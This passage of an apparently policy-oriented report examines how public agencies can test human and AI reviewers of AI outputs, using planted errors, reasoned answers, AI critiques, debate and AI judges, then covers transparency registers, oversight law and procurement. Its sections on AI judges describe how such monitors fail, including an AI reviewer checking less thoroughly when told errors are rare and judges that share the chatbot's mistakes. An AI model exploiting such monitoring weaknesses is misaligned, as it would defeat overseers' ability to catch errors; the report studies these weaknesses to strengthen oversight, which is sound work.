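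Regulators have not settled how good a reviewer must be. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still difficult to define when oversight is effective. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warns that merely including a person is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes. Measuring the share of errors that reviewers catch would at least give an agency better evidence of oversight than a chart showing that it has reviewers.

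### Testing staff fairly

The ICO suggests "mystery shopping" exercises, which give reviewers deliberately misleading information, as one way to check that human review is meaningful. But secretly testing staff can do harm, because reviewers who think management is trying to catch them out may start overriding correct answers to be safe, or stop reporting their own mistakes.

To be fair to reviewers, managers should tell them that the queue contains planted cases, without saying which, and explain how the results will be used. Staff should see their own results and be able to challenge an answer key they think is wrong, since they will sometimes be right. With only 20 planted errors per reviewer, individual scores are far too uncertain to justify disciplining or ranking anyone. Managers would do better to use the team's results to decide on training, staffing and whether to keep the system.

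The cases must also be fictional, and software must stop them before they trigger a payment or a letter. It would be wrong to plant an error in a real person's claim and rely on a reviewer to catch it.

Announcing the test may make reviewers more careful than usual, particularly if planted errors are common. The catch rate would then overstate how many errors they normally catch, so a low rate is even more worrying.

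### Aids to checking

The simplest aid is a quotation from the source beside each answer, as in Nava's chatbot. A more thorough one is to split the answer into separate claims, each with its own source. An answer about Maternity Allowance might contain one claim about who qualifies, another about how long payments last and a third about which form to use. The reviewer checks each claim separately, which makes a wrong one easier to spot.

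Splitting an answer into claims does not help reviewers catch omissions. If the answer leaves out an exception for disabled clients, the reviewer has no claim about it to check. For topics with well-known exceptions, the reviewer also needs a short list of the conditions an answer must mention.

Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, tested links of this kind on claims about visits to a shopping website. Pointing at a figure in the chatbot's answer opened a panel showing the steps that produced it. In the second of two experiments, 90 people rated ten claims, four of them wrong, on a scale from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). A third of the participants saw the links, a third program code, and a third no explanation.

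| Average rating | With links | With code | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct claims | 2.79 | 2.40 | 1.11 |
| Wrong claims | −2.17 | 0.03 | 1.63 |

Without an explanation, people rated the wrong claims higher than the correct ones. When people had links, the software had already marked the wrong claims in red and highlighted the mismatch in the panel, so the apparent improvement mostly shows that people believe a clear warning. The experiment does not show whether links help people find errors the software has missed, which are the ones a benefits reviewer most needs to catch.

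The code is more informative on this point because it came with no warnings. Seeing it lowered people's average rating of wrong claims to about neutral, even though 16 of the 30 were beginners at programming or had never programmed. Evidence can therefore make people more doubtful without a warning, but this group did not go as far as rejecting the wrong claims.

In the first experiment, links raised the average rating from 0.93 to 2.55, but every claim was correct, so the result doesn't show whether links would also make people trust wrong claims. Law and colleagues also didn't measure how people used the claims, only what they thought of them. They cite a more encouraging 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, which found that clickable sources made people rely more on right answers to general questions and less on wrong ones. Before adopting an aid, an agency should test it on wrong answers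 that come with a genuine but irrelevant quotation, like the misplaced tax-credit passage in Nava's chatbot.

### Answering first and giving reasons

Reviewers can also record their own answer before they see the AI's. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban report that wrong AI outputs sway staff less when staff have already made a judgment. This takes more time, since the reviewer has to do the whole task, and it works well only if she can do it. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and a reviewer working alone is right half the time, roughly like the Los Angeles caseworkers. If their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on more than half of all cases, and the AI will be right in most of those. Sending every disagreement to a specialist would overwhelm the specialist. If the reviewer were also right 90% of the time, she and the AI would disagree on fewer than one case in five, which a specialist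 could handle more easily.

Agencies can also require reviewers to write down why they accept or reject each output. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested this in a randomised experiment at an American university. Students wrote a short research proposal and received eight AI suggestions for improving it, four of which were deliberately flawed. One of these cited an invented theory. The 65 students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion accepted 65% of the flawed ones. The 64 who also had to give a reason accepted 41%. They accepted sound suggestions at least as often as the others, 86% of the time compared with 81%.

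Asking students for a separate decision on each suggestion made little difference without the reasons. About 31% of students in that group accepted all eight suggestions, compared with 32% in a third group who could accept everything with one click. An agency probably wouldn't gain much by adding more tick-boxes to its review screen.

The reasons students wrote were often shallow, such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Of the students who rejected the invented theory, only 14 mentioned that it was factually wrong. More of them rejected it because it did not suit their argument, so they might have accepted an invented theory that did. Tao and colleagues point out that writing a reason helps people use knowledge they already have but does not give them any they lack. It may therefore be most helpful to reviewers who already know the subject well and need the least help.

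The participants were also students, not officials, and half the suggestions were flawed, far more than in normal use. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of giving reasons from that of spending longer on the task. Among students who did not accept every suggestion, those giving reasons took a median of about five minutes, compared with two for the others. Even so, asking for reasons is a cheap remedy, with good evidence that it made people more selective rather than just more suspicious. In a benefits office, the form should ask which rule and which fact in the file support the decision, so that officials cannot just write "looks fine".

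### Using AI to help people judge AI

A second AI can help people judge the first AI's answers in two main ways. In a critique, it lists possible faults in an answer, and a person checks each one. In a debate, two models argue for different answers, and a person decides between them. Judging the argument may be easier than finding the answer, because each model has an incentive to expose the other's false claims.

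William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2022 that AI critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debates about stories that the human judges could not read. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. But the debaters could quote the story, and software confirmed that the quotations were genuine. A debate about benefits would need a similar check. It would also need the right regulation in the document collection, because if both models relied on last year's rule, the debate would not reveal the error.

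AI critics differ widely in how many errors they catch. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports a test on scientific papers with planted errors. Three of the strongest set-ups caught 57% to 73% of the subtlest errors. Two models trained specifically to review machine-learning papers caught less than 3% of the errors in their own field. A vendor's claim that its checker is a specialist is therefore no substitute for testing it on planted errors.

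Instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), an older open model, LLaMA-3.3-70B, identified 5.4% of the research proposals that experts considered unsound. With more aggressive instructions it identified 55.6%, but it also rejected about a quarter of the sound proposals, all of which it had previously passed. An agency that reports only the errors its AI judge catches could make almost any judge look better by instructing it to be harsher.

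AI reviewers can also check less thoroughly when they expect few errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI reviewer could look up facts to check drafts written by another AI. When researchers told it that 3% of drafts had errors, although the true figure was 30%, it made 7.2 fewer lookups on average than when it knew the true figure. Nine lookups were enough to catch every error. Instructions for an AI reviewer should leave out reassuring figures about the accuracy of the system it is checking.

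People then have to act on what the AI finds. In Chohlas-Wood's simulation of food-assistance checks, the method that combined AI flags with ordinary searches was hurt more by reviewers failing to correct flagged errors than by the AI missing errors. Reviewers searched unflagged cases in the ordinary way, but did not search flagged cases further after dealing with the flags. At least in high-risk cases, reviewers should keep looking for errors after they have dealt with the ones the AI flagged.

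### Where AI judges fall short of experts

Most of these tests had a known answer, but *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) covers questions that call for expert judgment. It asked AI models which of two research proposals on AI safety was better, and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the experts' labels on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. The margin of error was about 10 points either way, so Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from guessing. Almost all the other models did no better than chance.

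The models' choices also depended on irrelevant details, such as which of the two proposals came first. Swapping the order could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points, according to Baig and colleagues. An agency that uses an AI judge to compare answers should run each pair in both orders and treat the result as inconclusive if the verdict changes.

The experts had trouble too. Before discussion, their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, little better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% for judgments in which researchers reported strong confidence after discussing the proposals with a colleague. This figure measures agreement with researchers outside that discussion, so the rise was not simply due to partners persuading each other. Discussion alone did not improve agreement, which was 49% afterwards across all confidence levels. *TASTE*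 then kept only pairs with a clear gap between the scores. That is sensible for a test of AI but would be a mistake in a benefits office, because the cases that divide specialists are often the ones that most need a decision.

A reader of the post announcing *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Before the discussion, the researchers had 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals on their own, or six minutes per proposal. More time might have raised both scores. For now, an agency can reasonably use an AI judge it has tested to check whether an answer matches a regulation, but AI judges are a poor replacement for specialists on matters of judgment.

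### When the judge shares the system's errors

An AI judge built on the same model as the chatbot may have learned the same false information. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 errors, and a judge would normally catch 80 of them. If 50 of the errors come from an outdated rule that both models learned in training, the judge will miss all 50. It will catch 40 of the other 50, so 60 errors will get through instead of 20.

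Planted errors may not reveal this, because specialists tend to invent mistakes that the model would not make. The agency also has to test the judge on errors that specialists have found in the chatbot's real answers. Using a judge from another company may help, but models trained on much the same text can share mistakes. Changing the model will not help if the judge and the chatbot both rely on the same outdated page.

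### When no competent evaluator can be found

A small council may still have nobody who knows both immigration law and Somali, and no budget to hire someone who does. It should first try to borrow such a person from another council, a tribunal service or a legal aid group. If that fails, it can change what it asks the AI to do.

The council can narrow the AI's task to finding the relevant official page instead of writing an answer. A caseworker who doesn't know whether advice on housing rights is correct can usually tell whether a page is about housing rights. The AI can then no longer invent a rule, though the service becomes less convenient and people can still misread the page.

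The council can **limit the AI to topics that its evaluators understand** and send other questions to staff. Suppose 150 of every 1,000 questions are on hard topics, where the AI is right 60% of the time, and it is right 95% of the time on the rest. If the AI answers everything, it makes about 103 errors. If it refuses the hard questions, it makes about 43, or about 55 if it fails to recognise a fifth of them as hard.

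The council should define the hard cases by facts it can identify in advance, such as the topic or the person's immigration status. If it relied on the AI's own measure of uncertainty, it would miss the cases where the AI is confident but wrong. Refusal also disadvantages the people refused, who tend to have the most complicated lives and may wait longest for help. If no member of staff can answer the 150 questions either, refusing them only hides the council's lack of expertise.

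I would not deploy a system for decisions about income, care or immigration status unless someone can establish what a right output looks like, reviewers catch most of the serious errors planted to test them, and the agency can find and repair the errors that get through. A good average score does not make up for failing any of these conditions. Oversight should match the stakes, and the EDPS (2026) accepts lighter arrangements for low-risk uses but asks for robust, fail-safe ones where the risk to people is high.

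Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban similarly urge agencies to be extremely cautious about adopting AI if they lack the staff to oversee it in the long term and to withdraw it if needed. If reviewers of a running system fall behind, they suggest that agencies consider presuming in the claimant's favour until someone can check the case. The consequences of the reviewer shortage then fall on the agency, which can do something about it.

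Unaided staff make mistakes too, so keeping AI out does not make a service safe. If an agency believes the AI would do better, it can run the system on past cases and withhold the results from everyone until it finds a specialist who can mark them.

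## Publishing the results and answering for them

An agency that tests its system and its reviewers collects a file of scores, corrections and decisions. The file makes the agency accountable only if someone outside can read it, question the agency about it and act on the reply. Often this does not happen. The agency may keep the file to itself, publish a summary that leaves out the failures, or publish full results for a version it no longer runs.

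### What an outsider needs

Suppose a legal aid lawyer suspects that a council's AI tool underestimates how much care her disabled clients need. The council has announced that the tool is "94% accurate", but that figure does not help her decide whether to bring a case.

| What the council should publish | What she can check with it |
|---|---|
| The criteria, including which errors count as serious | Whether "accurate" means what a claimant would take it to mean |
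| Who judged the outputs, who employs them and how many planted errors they caught | Whether they could recognise a wrong output, and whether they had a stake in the result |
| The sample: how many cases, how the council chose them, and which version it tested | Whether the results apply to the tool now in use |
| Results by group and topic, with the number of cases behind each | Whether the tool does worse for people like her clients |
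| Known failures | Whether her client's problem is new or one the council had decided to accept |
| Changes made, with dates and reasons | Whether the council acted on earlier findings |
| The responsible official | Whom to question |

The council cannot make all of this fully public. If only three claimants in a district have a rare condition, results for that group could identify them. Details of a fraud check could help people evade it. The council can give the complete figures to its auditor in confidence and say publicly that it has done so. It can also wait to publish its test questions until it has replaced them.

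The lawyer also needs somewhere to take what she finds, such as a court, an ombudsman or an elected representative. In January 2026 a British MP asked how many AI tools central government was using, what human oversight applied to AI-assisted decisions, and how the government enforced its transparency rules. Murray (2026), in *Government Departments*, replied for the government that no single mandatory system counts every tool in use. The minister pointed to general guidance on oversight but did not say what oversight applied. The answer gave little detail, but it put on the public record that the government had no complete count, which no department had disclosed in its entries on the transparency register.

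### The UK's transparency register

The register is a public collection of records about the algorithmic tools that public bodies use. Each record follows a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which the government first published in November 2021 and made mandatory for its departments in February 2024. Most countries require less. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) found that 58% of the 135 countries assessed had some framework on AI transparency, but only 18% required disclosure of the government's own systems.

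The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires a published record for any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or that deals with the public directly. A chatbot on a government website therefore needs a record even if it makes no decisions. The requirement starts at the pilot stage and applies to departments and other central bodies that serve the public. Publishing a record is only recommended for councils, which decide on social care and housing.

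Few claimants will ever read a record. The template in the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) allows for this with a short description for everyone and a longer part mainly for journalists, campaigners and other public bodies. According to the Open Government Partnership, members of the public who took part in research for the standard liked the idea that the information would be available but wanted specialists to examine it for them. This division of labour is reasonable if the longer part contains enough detail for specialists to scrutinise.

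The register has no legal force. Murray explained that the government enforces it through spending controls, which require a team to commit to publishing a record before it receives money for a tool. The UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025) describes a softer rule, under which only some spending requests have to address the commitment, and a team that answers "no" has to explain why but is not automatically rejected. Spending controls are also a weak way to keep records current, because the team already has its money by the time the record goes out of date.

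Outsiders cannot easily tell how complete the register is. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all the tools they had identified as of that March, giving "a full picture" of central government's use. But departments identified the tools themselves, and the claim does not cover their associated public bodies or tools introduced after March 2025. The number of records has also caused confusion. The Government Digital Service reported more than 70 in May 2025, but six months later Murray (2025), in *Public Sector*, told Parliament that there were "over 36". By April 2026 there were 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*.

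In March 2026 the Government Digital Service also evaluated how well the records increase public understanding and trust. Trust is a poor measure of a register's success, because a frank record of a bad system ought to lower trust in it and a vague record might raise it. A more useful measure would be how often someone used a record to question a department, and how often the department then changed something.

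Australian agencies have had to publish AI transparency statements since February 2025, but ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that many were hard to find or uninformative. Scotland's register also includes systems still under development and lets the public send feedback, according to the Scottish Government's *Data on Information pertaining to its Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy*. Feedback at that stage can still affect whether a project goes ahead.

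### GOV.UK Chat's record

The record for the government's chatbot, DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, is one of the easier ones to check because so much else about the system is public. The record is quite detailed about the engineering, including the exact model, how the search divides up pages and how the system screens out personal data. It has much less information about whether the chatbot's answers are right.

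| Subject | What the record contains | What an outsider still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Users can see the source pages and should check them | How many live answers staff review, and how many users open the sources |
| Appeals | None, because the tool neither makes nor assists decisions | Where to report a harmful answer, and who must reply |
| Performance | The methods of evaluation, and a claim of "beating industry standards" | Scores, sample sizes and results by topic |
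| Evaluation data | Test questions with ideal answers, not public "at present" | Whether the questions cover difficult exceptions |
| Scale | A four-week test with up to 2,000 users | How many people use it now |

The entry on human review leaves the checking to the user. Staff do evaluate answers, as the record explains elsewhere, but only the person who receives a particular answer is expected to verify it before acting, and she may not know enough to notice a missing exception. Jeni Tennison, who chairs an advisory panel on AI for the Government Digital Service, doubts that warnings are enough in the public sector. In *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2026), she points out that wrong advice can harm the citizens who follow it and reduce trust in public services. The panel can challenge project teams, but it is an advisory pilot and cannot impose consequences.

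The entry on appeals is correct but incomplete. If the chatbot wrongly tells a woman that she cannot claim a benefit, and she never applies, there is no official decision to appeal against. The template handles such cases badly because its question is about appeals, which suit a system that decides claims, whereas an advice service needs a way to correct its advice. Users can send feedback from a menu in the app, as Which? explains, but that does not entitle them to a reply or compensation.

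Evidence of a wrong answer may also disappear before the user discovers the mistake. The app keeps a user's conversations for 90 days, and the government keeps its own copy for 12 months. Someone who asked in June 2026 whether a gift would be taxable in that tax year might not file the return until January 2028, 19 months later, when both copies would be gone. Keeping everyone's questions for longer would reduce privacy, but the app could let users save a dated copy of an answer with its sources.

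GDS has published accuracy scores for the chatbot in blog posts, so the missing figures are not secret. But GDS chooses what to include in its blog posts, while a register is supposed to give the same information about every tool. Publishing some of the test questions would help other public bodies as well as critics. Tennison reports that evaluation is especially hard for public bodies that lack collections of questions with correct answers, and GDS has such a collection.

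The record is also out of date. Its only date is 7 October 2025, and on 9 June 2026 it still described the four-week test, after which users would lose access. By then GDS had made the chatbot available to every registered user of the app. No later version appears to be available. Anyone relying on the register would conclude that the chatbot was a small experiment that had ended.

The work involved can hardly explain why records go out of date, since the government's guidance estimates that writing a whole record takes three to five hours once the team has the information. Requiring teams to update a system's record before a new version goes live would prevent the problem. Teams already have to assemble test results before a release, so they could publish them at the same time and keep earlier versions of the record for comparison.

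### What the law requires

Binding rules go further than the register in some respects, but they apply mainly to systems that help make decisions.

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject an output and stop the system. Article 26 sets duties for the organisations that use the systems, and Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first use. None of these duties applies yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits eligibility, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

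In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which gave federal agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The memorandum does not bind the states, which run food assistance and unemployment insurance day to day.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments and covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. Departments fill in a questionnaire that places each system at one of four impact levels, and the requirements increase with the level.

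The UK rewrote its data protection rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. They give people safeguards when an organisation makes a significant decision about them without "meaningful human involvement". Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

| | EU AI Act (high-risk systems, from December 2027) | US memorandum M-25-21 | Canada's directive | UK data protection law |
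|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent reviewers | Yes: competence, training, authority and support | Training and assessment for those who operate the AI | Staff training; a human makes the final decision at the two highest levels | No detailed standard in the Act; the ICO expects knowledge, experience, authority and independence |
| Testing | Developers test before sale; public bodies monitor use | Before deployment, then continuing monitoring | Before launch, including for bias, then monitoring; peer review above the lowest level | None in the rules on automated decisions |
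| Feedback from those affected | Encouraged, not required | Required where appropriate | The questionnaire asks about consultation | People can comment on decisions about themselves |
| Publication | Public bodies register their use, with a summary of the rights assessment | A yearly list of AI uses, and summaries of any waivers | The impact assessment, peer review findings and information on effectiveness | No public record; the person concerned gets information |
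| Redress | Explanation of certain decisions, and complaints to a regulator | Human review and appeal where appropriate | Departments must tell people how to challenge a decision | Human intervention and the right to contest the decision |

Canada's rules make the most information public, and the EU's most clearly require reviewers to have authority as well as training. The American memorandum covers all five subjects, but the phrase "where appropriate" leaves much to each agency's discretion, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive the practices. None of the four requires a public body to publish how many errors its reviewers catch.

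Under the British safeguards, a person can demand human intervention only if no human was meaningfully involved in the decision, so an agency can take this right away by adding a reviewer whose involvement is meaningful. A claimant can't tell whether it was, because they have no way of knowing how long the official spent reading the file. Claimants do keep their ordinary right to appeal under benefits law.

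All four sets of rules also largely fail to cover public advice chatbots. GOV.UK Chat does not decide anyone's claim, and a similar service would probably fall outside the main duties in the other three places too. The UK register has no legal force, but of the British and foreign rules discussed here, it most clearly requires a public account of how such a chatbot was evaluated.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

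Laws that require a human reviewer rest on the assumption that the reviewer can do the job. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents, court rulings and other texts. He argued that this assumption is usually false and makes governments less accountable. By human oversight he meant a person's judgment of a particular output, the narrow definition used earlier.

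Twenty of the documents restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means. Green objected that an agency can escape such a rule by having an official approve whatever the computer produces. Another 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion to disagree with the computer. The remaining seven called for "meaningful" oversight without defining the term precisely. They generally meant that reviewers can override the system, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information.

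Green compared these expectations with research on how people use algorithms. London police monitoring a live facial recognition system judged its matches correct three times as often as they really were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations of an algorithm's output sometimes made people trust the output more even when it was wrong. Training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it.

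He saw a contradiction behind these results. Agencies adopt an algorithm because they think it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes. Wisconsin's Supreme Court faced a similar contradiction in 2016, when it allowed judges to use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score, but there is no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence.

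If a human reviewer is supposed to make a faulty tool safe, accountability suffers, because leaders can approve the tool with an easy conscience and blame the reviewer when it fails. Green's main example is a Black man in Detroit whom police arrested after a false facial recognition match. The officers who used the system had done a poor job, but they had not chosen it. The companies behind the technology and the police chief both blamed the officers. The chief spoke of "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

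Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm before they use it, at least where the stakes are high. Some uses would be prohibited; critics put police facial recognition in this category. For the rest, the agency would consider how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in tests. Green does not conclude that governments should remove reviewers or abandon algorithms.

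| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used only where research shows a benefit | People only |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used only where research shows a benefit |

Checking whether a reported wage is below a fixed limit would belong in the bottom left, and too much human involvement there could make decisions worse. Deciding whether a parent had a good reason for missing an appointment needs much more discretion.

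If the agency wanted people and the algorithm to work together, it would have to show that they can. Green suggests starting with inexpensive experiments on members of the public, then testing the people who would use the system. The agency would keep monitoring after adoption, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

The agency would then publish its justification and seek approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model for local government is an ordinance that Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed in 2018. City departments there must report on any surveillance technology they want to use, and the city council discusses the report at an open meeting before voting. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the "notice and comment" procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and responds to them in the final version. This is a weaker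 check because the agency still makes the decision, although a court may later review whether it took the comments seriously.

### How far the argument holds

Green's evidence is strongest for predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which a judge cannot look up. A benefits official can look up whether a rule allows a deduction, so an official who knows the rules and has time to consult them has a much better chance of catching an error. Green himself cites one encouraging evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's mistaken scores. But the Los Angeles caseworkers did badly on questions that had definite answers, so an agency cannot assume that its own reviewers will do well. Green's demand for evidence before adoption therefore makes sense even for someone less pessimistic about the likely result.

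The rules have also partly addressed his criticism since 2022. He found no policy that required agencies to test people and algorithms together before deployment. The American memorandum now requires testing that reflects real conditions, and the EU Act mentions automation bias, but neither sets a minimum level of performance for the reviewers.

Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection, about the burden of procedure. In *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, they argue that regulators are wrong to require the same safeguards for every use of AI in a sensitive field. They describe nine uses in unemployment insurance, ordered from least to most probable influence on the outcome. At the low end, software gathers documents into a single file or turns scanned forms into text. Further along, it checks draft decisions for errors, answers claimants' questions or flags suspected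 fraud. At the high end, it decides claims with no human review.

They argue that public consultation makes sense for the last of these, but not for a tool that searches for documents. They also warn about an unlimited right to opt out of AI. If many claimants refused to let software check their forms for blank answers, the agency would have to run two systems, and everyone might wait longer. Delay harms claimants. American states paid 97% of first unemployment benefits on time before the pandemic, but less than 60% when claims surged.

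Martin and colleagues base their case on the 1976 Supreme Court decision *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which they read as requiring procedures to match the risk involved. They would have agencies develop systems in small steps with the people affected, then regularly set aside a random sample of outputs for people to check. They call this a "human alongside the loop". This approach avoids the main weakness Green describes, since nobody has to catch every error as it happens. It also helps the agency keep staff who can still do the work themselves, but it does not help a claimant whose case falls outside the sample.

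They were writing about an earlier American memorandum, but M-25-21 also separates uses that trigger the minimum practices from those that do not. It probably excludes more of the minor uses that worried them, because its test is whether the output is a principal basis for the decision.

Green wants prior approval only above some threshold of risk, so the two positions are closer than they look. The harder problem is deciding which tools exceed that threshold. Martin and colleagues treat converting scanned forms to text as almost harmless, but according to the UK register's policy, a tool that reads some handwriting badly could affect whether people's applications succeed. The same software is therefore in scope when it is used on application forms but not when it is used on archives. A summary can affect a claim just as much if it leaves out the sentence in which the claimant mentions her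 disability.

An agency can measure a tool's influence directly by giving officials the same past files with and without the tool, then counting how many decisions change and in which direction. A tool that changes almost no decisions may need only a short public record and occasional random checks. If a tool changes one decision in ten, the case for a full justification and outside approval is much stronger, regardless of how the supplier describes the tool.

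Democratic approval has its own problems. Green accepts that getting the public to participate properly is still difficult. Councillors may know no more about the system than the public does, and most voters will never claim the benefit in question, so a majority could approve a tool that treats a small group badly. The agency would also have to return to the council with new results whenever it changed the model. Otherwise it could cite the old vote to defend a version that nobody had approved.

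The approach at least rightly holds the official who signed the justification responsible. That official can't later blame a caseworker for failing at a task that no one had shown to be possible. Green would still hold frontline staff responsible for what their employer could reasonably have expected of them.

### Who keeps the evidence

All of these schemes need someone inside the agency to produce the records, and it is often unclear who that is. In *Improvising Accountability*, Gagua (2025) followed a Dutch regulator that was developing AI to help choose which sites to inspect. Between October 2023 and June 2025, she interviewed 15 people, including data scientists, inspectors and managers, sat in on five meetings and read internal documents. One manager told her, "We thought legal was handling the risk documentation, but they assumed we had it."

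Staff were expected to make the systems transparent, but nobody had settled who owned the data, the outputs or the paperwork. Gagua calls this "responsibility without mandate". Staff worked out their own guidelines as they went. One team built a tool to show how much each factor had contributed to a prediction, then realised that most users did not understand it.

She sees this improvisation as a sign of resilience and questions whether more formal procedures are the answer. Her findings are preliminary and come from one agency, but they are a useful warning against judging an organisation by its policies alone. A serious drawback of improvisation, though, is that when a team settles a question in conversation and writes nothing down, an outside auditor cannot later find out what the team knew or why it acted. The agency could leave its staff free to work out good methods and still name one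 person who must keep the results.

That person may find that the supplier holds much of the evidence. British ministers say suppliers must provide enough information for the register, subject to exemptions for commercial secrets. In its policy, the UK government advises public bodies to state this requirement when they invite bids, before they choose a supplier and lose most of their bargaining power. It also warns that applying the commercial exemption too broadly would defeat the register's purpose.

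*Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn general principles into contract terms. "Human oversight", for example, becomes a requirement that an official can override every recommendation and that the system logs both the recommendation and the final decision. The buyer can make such a term compulsory, use it to compare bids, or test the system against it before accepting the system. Other suggestions include records of which model version was running, access for auditors, and the buyer's approval for updates. Abbasi and colleagues based the proposals on a review of existing research and have not yet tested them in real purchases.

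The acceptance test matters most, because a supplier can satisfy many of these terms on paper. An override button meets the requirement even if it takes six screens to reach or officials have no time to use it. Abbasi and colleagues recommend realistic trials with representative users. A public body could plant errors in those trials and withhold part of the payment until its own staff catch an agreed share of them.

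The contract should also settle who may see the evidence. An agency that can read the supplier's logs but must keep them confidential may be able to fix a fault but not explain it to a tribunal. The agency needs the right to publish its own test results, to give full records to courts and auditors, and to keep those records after the contract ends. Otherwise, an agency that changes supplier in 2027 may have nothing to show a claimant who asks in 2028 why it cut her care.
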